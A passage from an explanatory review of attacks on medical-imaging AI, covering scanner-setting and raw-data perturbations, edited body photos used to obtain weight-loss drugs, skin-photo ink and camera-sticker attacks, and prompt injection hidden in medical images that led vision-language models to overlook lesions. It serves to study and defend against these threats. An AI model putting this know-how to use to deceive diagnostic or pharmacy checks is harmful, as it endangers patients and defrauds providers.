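Byra and colleagues call these changes small, but they limited only how much the settings could change, not how much the pixels could change as a result. In the example, the change in attenuation adds 0.375 decibels per centimetre of depth at the probe's frequency of about 2.5 megahertz. By the formula above, a 30-decibel echo from just under the skin would become about 4 grey levels darker, and an equally strong echo from 10 centimetres deep would become about 19 levels brighter. If the software corrects for attenuation along the sound's path both down and back, the deep echo would brighten by about 41 levels instead.

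Someone comparing the two images side by side could probably see the difference. A doctor who saw only the altered image might find nothing odd, since brightness varies between examinations. But the paper doesn't report showing the images to doctors, so we don't know whether they would have noticed the change or read the images differently.

The experiment also doesn't show whether the 48% would hold for patients new to the model, because the training images included those of the same 33 patients, computed with the normal settings. The team ran everything offline on saved signals. A real attacker would need the raw data and repeated access to the model, and would have to find the right settings for each patient before the scanner sent the image on. Nobody tested whether one fixed change of settings would mislead the model about many patients.

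### The breast-ultrasound study

In an earlier study, *Impact of Ultrasound Image Reconstruction Method on Breast Lesion Classification* (2019), Byra, Sznajder and colleagues, an overlapping team, used raw signals from 231 breast masses, 82 of them malignant. They trained three classifiers, each built on a different neural network, on images computed with a brightness threshold of 50 decibels. They then tested the classifiers on images computed with thresholds between 45 and 55 decibels, a range doctors typically use.

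The team optimised the settings against the models, though the abstract could suggest that they only varied them. For each mass and each model, they tried a range of thresholds and kept the one that gave the worst answer, meaning the lowest cancer score for a malignant mass and the highest for a benign one. They also recorded the threshold that gave the best answer. The table gives each model's AUC for telling malignant masses from benign ones.

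| Network | 50 decibels for every mass | Worst threshold for each mass | Best threshold for each mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.858 | 0.592 | 0.970 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.829 | 0.584 | 0.961 |
| InceptionResNetV2 | 0.860 | 0.687 | 0.963 |

A clinic that used 47 decibels for everyone would get a result between the worst and best columns, but the study doesn't report any such result. We therefore can't use the study to estimate how much harm an ordinary mismatch in settings would do.

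The "worst" column also assumes an attacker who knows every diagnosis and wants the models to get every one wrong. An attacker who only wanted to hide cancers would choose the lowest score for every mass, which would lower the benign scores too and probably reduce the AUC by less. The effect on a single patient can still be large. One benign mass had cancer scores of 0.31, 0.38 and 0.23 from the three models, and a different threshold raised these to 0.62, 0.68 and 0.36, so two of the models misclassified it.

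Byra and colleagues note in the breast study that clinical ultrasound scanners usually give no access to raw signals and that hospitals don't store them. This is a serious obstacle to the attack as they carried it out. However, changing the thresholds mostly stretches or compresses the grey levels, so an intruder could probably imitate the effect by adjusting the brightness and contrast of the finished image. The intruder could do this anywhere on the image's route, without touching the scanner.

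### Raw data in CT and MRI

CT and MRI scanners often take fewer measurements than they need to determine the picture fully, to reduce radiation or shorten the scan. Many pictures then fit the data, and the software has to choose one. Conventional methods use a fixed rule, such as total variation, which favours pictures with smooth areas and few edges. Newer methods use a neural network that has learned from earlier scans what such pictures usually look like.

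Granstedt, Kc and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (2025) warn in *Hallucinations in medical devices* that these networks can be unstable, meaning a small change in the measurements can cause a large change in the picture. They are especially concerned about errors that look like real anatomy. A radiologist who thinks conventional smoothing has blurred a lesion can turn the smoothing off, but may be unable to recognise a false structure without a reliable picture to compare it with.

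Most experiments on this problem change the raw measurements rather than the settings. They are still relevant because they show what someone could do to the image before it is saved as a file.

In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Low dose CT Recovery*, Gandikota, Chandramouli and colleagues (2024) compared six ways of computing a chest CT, two conventional and four using neural networks. They simulated the measurements and assumed the attacker knew the method completely. They first tried to damage the whole picture as much as possible while changing each measurement by at most 1% of the normal range. They measured the damage by PSNR, a score in decibels that is higher the closer a picture is to the correct one. PSNR fell from 30.4 to 25.2 for filtered back projection, the traditional method, and from 35.7 to 9.5 for the network that had produced the best pictures from clean data. But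 a picture that bad would probably just lead to a repeat scan.

Their other attack is more relevant to hospitals. It targeted a single lung nodule and tried to change whether a second network classified it as malignant, while leaving the rest of the image almost unchanged. This worked in almost every test scan with all six methods, including the conventional ones. The team chose a second network trained to resist adversarial perturbations, so that only a visible change to the nodule would alter its classification. In effect, a tiny perturbation of the raw data changed how the nodule looked in the finished image. No radiologist assessed the altered nodules, so it's unclear how many would have changed a human reading.

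Perturbations computed for one method also damaged other methods' pictures to varying degrees, so an attacker might not need to know exactly which method the scanner uses. But Gandikota and colleagues tested this only for damage to the whole picture, not for the attack on nodules.

Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026), in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, tried to make two networks add a false detail to brain and knee scans. The detail was a short white line in the middle of the picture. Write $z$ for the raw data, $F$ for the network that turns it into a picture, and $t$ for the picture with the line drawn in. The attacker looks for a small change $d$ that minimises

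$$\underbrace{\text{mean}\,\big(F(z+d)-t\big)^2}_{\text{where the line should be}} + \underbrace{\text{mean}\,\big(F(z+d)-F(z)\big)^2}_{\text{everywhere else}}, \qquad |d_i| \le e.$$

The first term rewards adding the line, and the second penalises any other change. When the team converted the clean and perturbed data into images without a network, the images were almost identical, with an average PSNR of at least 50 decibels. With the networks, the average fell to between 26 and 42 decibels, depending on the network and the type of scan.

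The attack often changed more than it was supposed to. Some brain images gained what looked like extra folds, and the joint changed shape in some knee images. Buğday and colleagues identified these errors themselves, so this is weaker evidence than a blind test with radiologists would be. They suggest that an attacker could use the same method to add a convincing tear to an image of a healthy knee, but they did not test this.

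They also tested whether a hospital could detect the attack by computing each picture a second time with total variation and comparing the two versions. This didn't work, because the versions differed by almost the same amount for clean and perturbed scans. The method also relies on the conventional picture being correct, and Gandikota and colleagues' results suggest that an attack on a small area can alter it too, at least in CT.

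Researchers disagree about whether neural networks are more sensitive to worst-case changes than conventional methods. The review *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* (2024) found no conclusive evidence that they are. Researchers may disagree partly because their studies define damage differently. In the CT experiments, the networks did much worse than conventional methods when the attacker tried to ruin the whole image, but both kinds of method failed when the attacker tried to change one nodule.

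Comparing two images from the same network gave better results than comparing two methods. In *Training-Free Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-Based MRI Reconstruction*, Saberi, Zhang and Akcakaya (2025) use the reconstructed image to simulate what the scanner would have recorded with a different selection of measurements. They then run the same network on the simulated data. The second image should match the first if the scan is clean, but a perturbation disrupts the match. When the images differ, they search for a small correction to the input that makes the two agree again. This correction substantially reduced the damage, even when the attacker knew about the defence.

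Saberi and colleagues don't expect anyone to carry out such an attack, because MRI reconstruction takes place inside closed, proprietary systems. They study it to find out how badly a network can fail, since ordinary noise or patient movement might cause similar errors. *Adversarial Robustness of MR Image Reconstruction under Realistic Perturbations* (2022) partly supports this concern. In that study, small rotations, which resemble patient movement, made networks lose diagnostic information when the researchers chose the most damaging ones.

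The argument about closed systems is convincing for perturbations of raw data, which an attacker would have to insert in the middle of the scanner's calculation, but less so for settings that an operator can change from a menu.

Two recent studies are more closely related to scanner settings. *On The Role of K-Space Acquisition in MRI Reconstruction Domain-Generalization* (2025) calculates worst-case changes to the pattern that determines which measurements an MRI scanner takes, in order to train networks that can cope with differences between scanners. In *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026) attacked a network that looks for objects in test scans of a plastic block to help hospitals choose a suitable radiation dose. Using the network's weights, they made it misjudge up to 75% of the images. The attack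 changed pixels, not settings. Speculatively, if a hospital relied on such a network, someone who fooled it might cause the hospital to choose a poor setting for every later patient.

### Telling an attack from an ordinary adjustment

Operators and engineers routinely change scanner settings for good reasons. An ultrasound operator may adjust the thresholds during an examination to bring out an edge or a texture. Settings vary a lot even in breast screening. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect the Output* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) covers 498 UK mammography systems. It reports up to seven versions of the workstation software in use for a single model. The five screening units with Fujifilm systems each processed their images differently, and Siemens systems ran at 80% to 150% of the standard radiation dose.

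Such differences can affect a model without any attacker. Mackenzie and colleagues describe a screening study in which a software update caused a barely visible change in image sharpness. The AI then recommended several times as many women for further tests, and the number returned to normal only after its decision threshold was adjusted. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (2026), setting a separate threshold for each type of device cut the number of mammograms that the AI flagged by nearly a third.

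People may be less sensitive to these differences than software is. AuntMinnieEurope's *Mammographic image quality impacts performance of AI more than radiologists* describes a test in which researchers added common faults, such as noise and blur, to 80 mammograms. The faults affected the performance of the two commercial AI systems more than that of the 13 radiologists.

An attacker could take advantage of this. Anyone who discovered the altered settings would probably blame a careless operator or a recent update, neither of which could explain a pasted-in tumour.

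A fault and an attack would still tend to leave different patterns. A bad update affects everyone scanned on the machine, so the share of patients the model flags may jump, as it did in the screening study. An attack on one patient would not noticeably change that share. It might be visible in the image's DICOM header, where mammography systems record their processing settings, because unusual values would stand out in a clinic that never changes them. Checking the header would be of little use in ultrasound, where operators adjust settings for individual patients.

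Even in mammography the check is difficult, because each manufacturer stores the settings in a different place, often as a string of letters and numbers with no key. On some Hologic systems a single header entry contains 145 separate values. Mackenzie and colleagues also report that hospital physicists do little routine testing of image processing. An intruder who controlled the scanner's software could presumably write the usual values into the header whatever the real settings were.

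### Remote control of a clinical scanner

No published test seems to show anyone remotely changing the image-processing settings of a scanner in clinical use. Manufacturers and hospitals don't publish every security test, so the lack of a published example is only moderate evidence that nobody has done it. Several published warnings describe flaws that an intruder might use as a first step.

The most recent case involves 24 CT scanners in the US. *GE HealthCare recalls 24 Revolution Apex CT systems over cybersecurity vulnerability* (Iversen, 2026) reports that the manufacturer began the recall in March 2026 because of a flaw in how AW Server, a GE server for viewing and processing scans, checks who is logging in. The FDA put the recall in the middle of its three severity classes and attributed the flaw to software design. A weak login might expose patients' images, but that doesn't mean an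 intruder could change how the scanner computes them.

An older flaw, MDhex-Ray, affected many more kinds of GE equipment, including CT, MRI, ultrasound and mammography machines. Miliard's *CISA says security vulnerability found in GE imaging and ultrasound devices* reports that it could have let an attacker reach the devices remotely and perhaps manipulate patient data. Digital Watch's *CISA issues alert about cybersecurity vulnerabilities in GE medical devices* notes that the attacker would first have needed access to the hospital's network, and that nobody was known to have exploited the flaw when CISA announced it. Manipulating data could mean altering stored images rather than controlling the settings that produce new ones.

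Some people can change these settings without exploiting a flaw, because doing so is part of their job. On Siemens mammography systems, for example, the company's engineer sets the dose level at the clinic's request, and some manufacturers adjust the image processing on site. An engineer or operator could make a harmful change in minutes. But most changes probably wouldn't make the model give the particular wrong answer they wanted, and without the model's scores they would have no obvious way to find one that did. An intruder with full control of the scanner's computer would find it easier to edit the finished image before it leaves the scanner.

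## Photos that patients send in

Patients who photograph their own bodies and upload the pictures control the images from the start. They can edit a photo, retake it or send somebody else's without breaking into any system. When an intruder alters a hospital scan, the patient is usually the victim, but patients who send in their own photos may gain from a false result, for example by getting a medicine that a pharmacy would otherwise refuse them. A digital signature would not help, because a patient can edit the photo before it is signed.

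### Edited photos and weight-loss injections

Wegovy and Mounjaro are prescription-only injections that reduce appetite. UK guidance typically reserves such drugs for people with a body mass index (BMI) of at least 30, or at least 27 if they also have a related condition such as high blood pressure, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Staying safe with online pharmacies*. BMI is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. Someone who is 1.65 metres tall and weighs 60 kilograms has a healthy BMI of 22. They would have to weigh about 82 kilograms to reach 30, so to qualify by photo they would have to look about 22 kilograms heavier.

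In *People with healthy BMI using AI to get weight-loss jabs* (STV News, January 2026), Cree-Summer Houghton, a reporter for the British broadcaster ITV News, describes testing whether edited photos could get her weight-loss drugs. She widened her waist, face and body in photos of herself and sent them to online pharmacies. One delivered Mounjaro two days after she applied, and within a week three companies had approved her and sent the drug. Three other women told her they had done the same, sometimes with only one edited image. One said taking, editing and uploading the photo took five minutes.

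The headline and PetaPixel's *British People Fatten Themselves With AI to Get Weight Loss Drugs* (2026) both mention AI, but Houghton describes her own tool only as basic editing software. She doesn't say how many pharmacies turned her down, so her test can't be used to calculate a success rate.

Ahsan Bhatti, superintendent pharmacist at the online pharmacy Quick Meds, reports a significant rise over six months in patients who use AI tools to alter their photos, often very subtly (*Ensuring patient safety*, The Pharmaceutical Journal, April 2026). Door frames and tiles may bend around an enlarged waist, shadows may not match the light in the room, and skin or fabric may look too smooth. Arms, hands and faces are harder to alter convincingly, so a large midsection may not match the limbs. Bhatti gives no numbers and can only know about the edits that staff noticed.

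Official figures don't fill this gap. The General Pharmaceutical Council (GPhC), which regulates pharmacies in Great Britain, received 1,307 concerns about weight-loss medicines and services in 2024 and 2025, according to its *Weight management medicines and services* (2026). About 11% were about how pharmacies checked BMI. Some people complained that a pharmacy relied on photographs that customers could easily manipulate, but they were not reporting actual fraud. The GPhC classified the concerns as they came in, without considering what investigators later found.

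Customers can also cheat without editing a photo. In a 2026 undercover test, the consumer organisation Which? gave an overweight tester's true weight but falsely claimed high blood pressure and supplied a fake GP address. Four large online pharmacies sent the injections anyway. In its 2024 test, Which? had passed several online consultations by stating a false weight, but by the 2026 test it found that pharmacies had tightened their weight checks and required photos. People may be editing photos because typing in a false weight no longer works.

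### The regulator's rule

The GPhC inspected all three pharmacies that had supplied Houghton. Two were not meeting all of its standards and the third was still under investigation, according to P3pharmacy's *ITV News reports photo-editing software used to obtain weight management drugs*. The regulator said it had acted against about 18 pharmacies over inadequate online checks, and told ITV that a single photo was not enough.

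That rule was already in force when Houghton applied. Since February 2025, GPhC's *Guidance for registered pharmacies providing pharmacy services at a distance* (2025) has required prescribers to verify a customer's weight, height or BMI independently, using a source other than the customer's own answers. GPhC's *Providing weight management services FAQs* lists a video consultation, an in-person meeting, the patient's clinical records and contact with their GP as acceptable methods. A phone call is not acceptable, and neither is a photo or pre-recorded video alone.

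The first reason the FAQs give is that weight is difficult to judge from a photo, especially for a BMI between 25 and 30. Another is that the photo could be digitally edited. The threshold for people with a related condition is a BMI of 27, which falls within that range. An applicant near the threshold might need only a slight edit, or just loose clothing and an unflattering angle, to appear to meet it.

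Houghton found that some pharmacies made it impossible to use her edited images, because they required a live video consultation, a photo beside a scale or real-time verification. These checks and the others in use leave different things for the pharmacy to take on trust:

| Check | Effect on an edited photo | What the pharmacy still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Uploaded photo | None, unless someone spots the edit | When the customer took it, and whether it is genuine |
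| Several photos, one showing the scale reading | The edits have to agree with one another | That all the photos are genuine |
| Photo taken live through the pharmacy's own tool | The customer has little chance to edit it | Any details the customer types in, such as height |
| Live video call | Staff can ask the customer to move or step on a scale | That nothing alters the video as it plays |
| Clinical records or the patient's GP | The photo no longer matters | That the recorded weight is recent |

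Altering live video is harder than widening a waist in a still photo, but possible. Attempts to fool ID.me's identity checks in 2020 included deepfakes.

Pharmacies often combine these methods. Superdrug Online Doctor's *Verifying your BMI for weight loss treatment* asks for three photos taken in one session, one showing the customer's feet on a scale and two showing the whole body. The company's guided camera tool sends the photos without saving them on the phone. PillSorted's *Why do I need to verify my BMI with a video* lists options including a short video recorded live in the pharmacy's system, a video call with clinical staff and an updated NHS record.

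A genuine photo can reveal that a patient misstated their weight. In *The Online GLP-1 Marketplace*, a US study by the STOP Obesity Alliance of 49 websites that sell GLP-1 drugs, testers applied for prescriptions. One site issued a prescription, then withdrew it because the photo did not match the stated weight.

### Whether people or software judged the photos

We don't know from Houghton's account or the regulator's statement who or what approved the edited photos. A prescriber may have believed them, software may have accepted them, or nobody may have examined them closely. So we can't count this case as an attack on a diagnostic model.

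Superdrug says its doctors review the photos. UK Meds' *FitXpress* (2025) describes software that calculates BMI from two live photos before a doctor reviews the order. UK Meds calls the software tamper-proof but gives no test results.

According to 3DLOOK's *Online pharmacy BMI verification* (2026), its FitXpress software predicts a person's weight from photos and combines it with a height the customer supplies. The pharmacy then compares the predicted weight with the stated one and decides how large a difference to accept. 3DLOOK also reports that its chief executive asked two general-purpose AI products to make her look 27 kilograms heavier. Both did so in seconds, although one changed her face. Nobody tested whether the images would get past a pharmacy, and 3DLOOK sells a solution to the problem it describes.

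When the GPhC inspected MedExpress, one of the pharmacies in the Which? test, the pharmacy was using software to check whether images were authentic. GPhC's *MedExpress (9012633)*, which sets out the pharmacy's improvement plan, records that inspectors still found no independent check of height, weight or BMI. MedExpress planned to accept only photos from the previous two months instead of 12. It also planned to have an AI model estimate BMI from the photo and to reject AI-generated images automatically, but later reported that live photo capture had replaced part of the plan. Nothing published links MedExpress to Houghton's test.

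A program that recognises AI-generated pictures might not have stopped Houghton, because she had stretched real photos. The Pharmaceutical Journal also raised doubts in May 2026 about how well automated systems detect manipulated photos.

Houghton's edit was a content edit, since it changed what the photo showed. It could mislead a doctor or a program that estimates weight, and she didn't need to know which would see it. An adversarial perturbation could at most mislead the program, but a doctor would still see a slim person.

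### Ink, light and camera angle in skin photos

Patients who send in skin photos can also influence a model by changing the scene before they take the picture. Much of the evidence comes from dermoscopy, in which a clinician photographs a mole through a lit magnifying device. These findings may not apply exactly to phone photos, which vary more in lighting, distance and focus.

Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association between surgical skin markings in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, tested how the violet ink that surgeons use to mark skin affects a commercial melanoma-detection network. They showed it images of 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas, with and without ink beside them. Without ink, the network correctly called 90 of the 107 moles harmless. With ink, it got only 49 right and raised false alarms on the rest, but it did not miss any melanomas. When the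 team cropped the images to remove most of the ink, it got 104 of the moles right.

The likely explanation is that doctors mark the lesions they intend to remove, so a network trained on their photos can learn to treat ink as a sign of cancer. Rulers may have the same effect. *CAMEO* (2026) points out that clinicians put rulers beside lesions that worry them, so a ruler tends to accompany melanoma for reasons unrelated to how the lesion looks. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images*, a later study, acknowledges that markings had caused false alarms but keeps marked images in its data. It describes the problem as less serious in its case because the data included no harmless moles for a network to misclassify.

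In *Physical Attacks in Dermoscopy*, Kügler and colleagues drew simple marks on the skin near moles and found that these could change a network's diagnosis. A patient could do this with a pen, without the model's weights or any image-editing skill.

Ink is easy to see, but it wouldn't normally change a dermatologist's reading of the mole. By that criterion, it is closer to a perturbation than to a content edit, even though nobody calculated it. A clinician can easily counter it by asking for another photo of clean skin.

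A patient may sometimes be able to change an AI's diagnosis just by taking another photo. HealthExec's *Skin cancer AI not quite ready for clinical primetime* describes tests in which Maria Wei and colleagues gave melanoma networks consecutive photos of the same lesions and photos with simple changes, such as a rotation. The networks misdiagnosed as many as 22% of images because of these differences. Anyone using an app that answers immediately could therefore take several unedited photos and keep the one with the preferred result. Patients might also be able to influence the result through colour, which depends on the lighting and the camera as well as on the skin.

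Training can make networks less sensitive to such differences. *Robustness of convolutional neural networks in recognition of pigmented skin lesions* (2021) tested three methods, and all three helped somewhat. But the gains were minor on natural variations in photos and larger on artificial ones, so a developer who tested only with artificial variations might overestimate the benefit.

These experiments are several years old, and a manufacturer could have retrained its network since, but research from 2026 suggests that the underlying problem remains. *CAMEO* still treats rulers, skin tone and the dark edges that some devices leave on a picture as misleading cues for melanoma classifiers. *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (2026) provides hand-drawn outlines of the ink marks in a widely used image collection so that networks can learn to recognise them. *Unsupervised Causal Prototypical Networks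 for De-biased Interpretable Dermoscopy Diagnosis* (2026) cites the ink study and a 2021 study by Winkler and colleagues on the scale bars in dermoscopic images. But none of this work measures how often ink would mislead a skin-cancer product on sale in 2026.

### A sticker on the camera

The evidence about phone apps is more direct. In *Mobile applications for skin cancer detection are vulnerable*, researchers calculated a faint pattern, printed it on a transparent sticker and put the sticker on a phone's camera. According to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Skin cancer detection apps shown vulnerable to camera sticker hacks, study finds*, they tested three apps without access to their code. The attack succeeded 50% to 80% of the time, and the researchers describe the change as visually imperceptible.

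The sticker adds a true adversarial perturbation before an image file exists to edit. A tool that makes customers take photos live would not stop it, because the photo would be genuine and recent. A check of the file for signs of editing would probably miss it too.

Melanoma images were consistently easier to attack with the sticker than images of harmless moles, but few patients with a melanoma would want the app to miss it. An exception might be a life insurance applicant who had to submit a skin photo. Someone might also secretly put a sticker on another person's phone. A patient who wanted an urgent appointment would need the app to call a harmless mole suspicious, and the sticker was less reliable at that.

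Attackers can also change the uploaded file. Moniak and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2025) tested three black-box attacks in *Impact of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Skin Imaging* and reliably made recent skin-image networks perform worse. However, an upload service may compress or resize the photo, which can weaken the perturbation.

### Written instructions inside an image

A patient could also hide written instructions in a photo, as Behrends describes for hospital images. This attack, called prompt injection, targets vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and answer in words.

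*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) reports 594 attempts at prompt injection on four general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In some attempts, the instructions were embedded in medical images in a form that people would not readily notice. All four models were susceptible, and the instructions could make them give harmful answers, such as overlooking a visible lesion.

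The hidden text can work like a perturbation, changing the model's answer while the picture looks normal to a person. Unlike a perturbation, it doesn't have to be calculated pixel by pixel. It also isn't a content edit in the usual sense, because it leaves the anatomy unchanged.

A conventional skin classifier outputs only a score for each diagnosis, so it can't follow an instruction hidden in a photo, though the letters might confuse it as ink does. The same probably applies to software built only to measure bodies. MedExpress did not say what kind of model would estimate BMI from its customers' photos, so we can't tell whether hidden text could have affected it.

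The 2025 study used models from 2024, so its results are a poor guide to how often an attack would succeed on a model from late 2026. Researchers still study the problem in medicine. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) covers models that advise surgeons.

A service that receives photos from strangers should probably treat any text in them as untrusted. It could search each upload for text and send suspicious photos to a person. It could also prevent the model from approving anything on its own, so an instruction that got through would change a recommendation rather than a prescription.

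### Why a patient would want an invisible perturbation

None of the accounts of the weight-loss frauds mentions an imperceptible perturbation, and the camera sticker was a research demonstration. But the signs Bhatti looks for would not reveal a perturbation. A pharmacist would see an ordinary photo of a slim person and, if the software had calculated a BMI of 31, would probably assume the calculation was wrong.

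Patients are in a better position to make a perturbation than most hospital intruders. Someone with a skin app can submit photo after photo and see the result each time, which is the repeated access that a black-box attack needs. An online pharmacy reveals much less, since the customer may learn only whether it approved the order. Dozens of failed applications might also attract attention.

For a weight photo, a perturbation would still be a worse choice than an edit that makes the body look heavier, because the perturbed photo would still show a slim customer. Even if software alone approved the order, the pharmacy would keep that photo alongside a claim of obesity. MedExpress's plan includes a weekly audit of the BMI evidence behind its supply decisions, and an auditor who opened the photo would see the mismatch.

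A patient who sends in a skin photo may later have to show the real mole to a doctor, who could see if the photo was of someone else's melanoma. But a perturbed photo of the patient's own harmless mole would match the skin, and the app would seem to have raised a false alarm. A patient could therefore use a perturbation to get an earlier appointment without leaving obvious evidence of fraud. Retaking the photo until the app raised a false alarm on an unaltered image would leave even less evidence, and wouldn't require computing a perturbation.

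## What an imperceptible perturbation needs to work in a hospital

Most people who might want to mislead a hospital's model can't test one image after another on it, as a patient can with a skin app. Researchers have disagreed since 2018 about whether anyone would attack such a model with an imperceptible perturbation. Those who expect such attacks point to the money that depends on medical images. Sceptics reply that attackers have easier ways to get what they want. The answer depends largely on whether an attacker can get to the image before it enters the model, knows enough about the model, can compute a change that survives the software in between, and can find a decision that nobody corrects.

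### Fraud against automated checks

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, base their case on American health insurance. Doctors and hospitals bill for each service, and insurers try to avoid paying for unnecessary ones. The paper cites an estimate that medical fraud may have cost as much as $272 billion in 2011. Finlayson and colleagues expected insurers to start requiring a diagnostic model to confirm certain diagnoses before paying. Anyone who could secretly change the model's answer would then control a lot of money.

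The main example is a dermatologist who removes harmless moles for profit. A court had recently sentenced a Florida dermatologist to 22 years in prison after more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. If an insurer ran every mole photo through a classifier, such a doctor could add noise to the photos that made the classifier label the moles as melanoma. The doctor could also choose borderline moles, so that a human reviewer would find the diagnosis hard to dispute. In two other examples, a drug company perturbs the scans in a clinical trial so that the software's tumour measurements favour the company, and an insurer perturbs photos of diabetic patients' retinas to avoid paying for surgery.

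A dishonest doctor could more easily submit a photo of somebody else's melanoma than perturb an image. Finlayson and colleagues reply that retinas, chests and patches of skin are often as individual as fingerprints, so an insurer could compare each image with the patient's earlier ones. A perturbation leaves these identifying features intact. In a later *Science* article, *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (2019), Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues predict that fraudsters will first submit photos of other patients' moles, then switch to perturbations after insurers start checking identities.

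The dental frauds described earlier fit the start of this prediction, since providers reused X-rays and insurers' software began checking for duplicates. But when British pharmacies began asking for photos, customers started editing what the photos showed. The dermatologist could likewise use an image editor to make the patient's own mole look malignant and leave the skin around it unchanged. The photo would pass an identity check, and a human auditor would see a melanoma. As with photos patients send in, a perturbation is safer for the fraudster than an edit only if someone might compare the photo with the real mole.

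Finlayson and colleagues also suggest that the dermatologist could continue the fraud "in perpetuity", which seems too strong. Doctors usually send removed moles to a pathologist, and an insurer could notice that one doctor's "melanomas" almost always turned out to be harmless.

In 2019 Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had found an advanced adversarial attack in health care. They argued that the incentive for one was still visible in upcoding (billing for a more expensive service than the one provided), which they called rampant. Upcoding also supports the sceptics, because it works without any machine learning.

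Honest doctors might also have a motive to alter images. *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning* (Slee, 2019) describes "workarounds", in which someone alters the input to a model to correct its mistake. If an insurer's classifier called a dangerous mole harmless, a doctor might change the photo to get the patient's treatment approved. Slee argues that nobody can tell such a workaround from an attack when the true diagnosis is uncertain. This adds to the people who might tamper with an image, but probably not to those who would compute a perturbation. Slee's own example is welfare caseworkers in Ontario, who learned to enter clients' data so that an automated system reached the decision they thought right.

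### Whether noise is easier to make than an edit

Bortsova and colleagues argue that faint noise was easier to make than a realistic edit and was sure to look natural. Image-editing software that takes written instructions has weakened this argument, because a forger no longer has to train a generator or collect a large dataset for a realistic edit.

Their other objections to edits still partly hold. A generator may change structures the forger wanted to keep, as the ones Wang and colleagues tested did. Nobody can guarantee a realistic result either, but a forger doesn't need a guarantee, and most of the X-rays Wang and colleagues edited got past the radiologists. The objections are stronger for CT, where published tests of general-purpose editors are harder to find.

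The two methods have also become less distinct. *CoRPA* (2025) uses a text-to-image model to produce misleading chest X-rays without access to the model it is attacking. This kind of generator can therefore be used to deceive software as well as radiologists.

A bigger problem is Bortsova and colleagues' comparison of how hard each kind of image is to produce. Anyone can add faint noise to a scan, but an attack needs noise that makes a particular model give a wrong answer. In their experiments, perturbations computed without access to the target model became visible before they worked well. Without that access, an attacker can therefore guarantee a natural-looking image only by using perturbations so weak that they often fail.

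### Simpler routes to the same result

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product or service that someone would want to attack, but could attack successfully only if nobody could distinguish the altered input from the original. They found no compelling example. Attackers often benefit from subtlety, for instance by going undetected for longer, but they can usually still succeed with a visible change or a different starting image.

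In their best-known example, Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker who wants self-driving cars to crash could simply knock over a stop sign. This takes no expertise, works in any light and from any angle, and already happens by accident. Many earlier papers had warned that an attacker could subtly alter the sign so that the car's software misread it.

Some attackers in a hospital would not need a perturbation, just as someone who can knock over a stop sign does not need to alter it subtly. An intruder who controls the model's server could change the model's answer directly, and one who can write to the archive could delete a scan. Someone who can only submit images, such as the dermatologist, can do neither, so Gilmer and colleagues' objection is weaker in that case.

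Even the dermatologist's altered image only has to look like a real photo of that mole, because the insurer's auditor never sees the original. Gilmer and colleagues call this a content-preserving change and treat it separately from an indistinguishable one. It gives the attacker much more freedom than a limit on each pixel. Shifting a whole image sideways by one pixel is hardly noticeable, but it changes many pixel values a lot. Finlayson and colleagues mention rotating a mole photo to a carefully chosen angle, which a dermatologist could explain as the way they happened to hold the camera.

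In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. The phishing pages described earlier, whose makers had cropped or blurred images without calculating anything, also come from their work.

Their explanation is that an attacker chooses the method that takes the least money and effort. They studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector whose workings they couldn't see, using as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners were the last to submit a solution and the third-placed team the first, so the number of queries is a poor measure of the human time an attack takes. Of 88 papers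 on attacks against machine learning that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave any cost in money.

They also argue that attackers have to get past a whole system, not just a single model. Facebook's spam detection, for example, has several layers, and the outermost ones block attacks that need many attempts. An insurer would presumably also check more than the photo, such as how often a doctor bills for the same procedure.

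This evidence would miss a perturbation that worked as intended, because a doctor or insurer would see an ordinary image and an ordinary software error, and nobody would report an incident. Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, still cites them for the lack of concrete evidence that any real intruder has used gradients to avoid detection.

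### Reaching the image before the model does

Levy and colleagues note that a medical attacker has an advantage over someone trying to fool a self-driving car, because the attacker can alter the digital file directly instead of designing a pattern that works on a physical object. Medical images are also highly standardised. Radiographers position every patient in much the same way for a chest X-ray, so lighting and camera angle can't spoil the perturbation.

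The dermatologist can work on a photo for a week before submitting a claim, while an intruder has to alter a scan before the archive forwards it. The dermatologist can also choose which mole to photograph, and one that the classifier scores as 45% likely to be malignant needs a much smaller perturbation to be classified as malignant than one it scores at 1%. An intruder who wants to change one person's diagnosis has to work with that person's scan.

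Finlayson and colleagues tested one attack that avoids the time limit, a conspicuous patch that covers part of the picture and works on any image. Even when they designed the patch on a different model from the one they attacked, it cut the accuracy of three medical classifiers to below 10%. Ordinary pieces of other medical images, pasted in the same way, left accuracy between 67.5% and 92.1%. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that an eye doctor could fix such a patch to a camera lens. But anyone who opened the picture would see the patch, so the attack would work only where no one looks at the images.

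### Knowing the model

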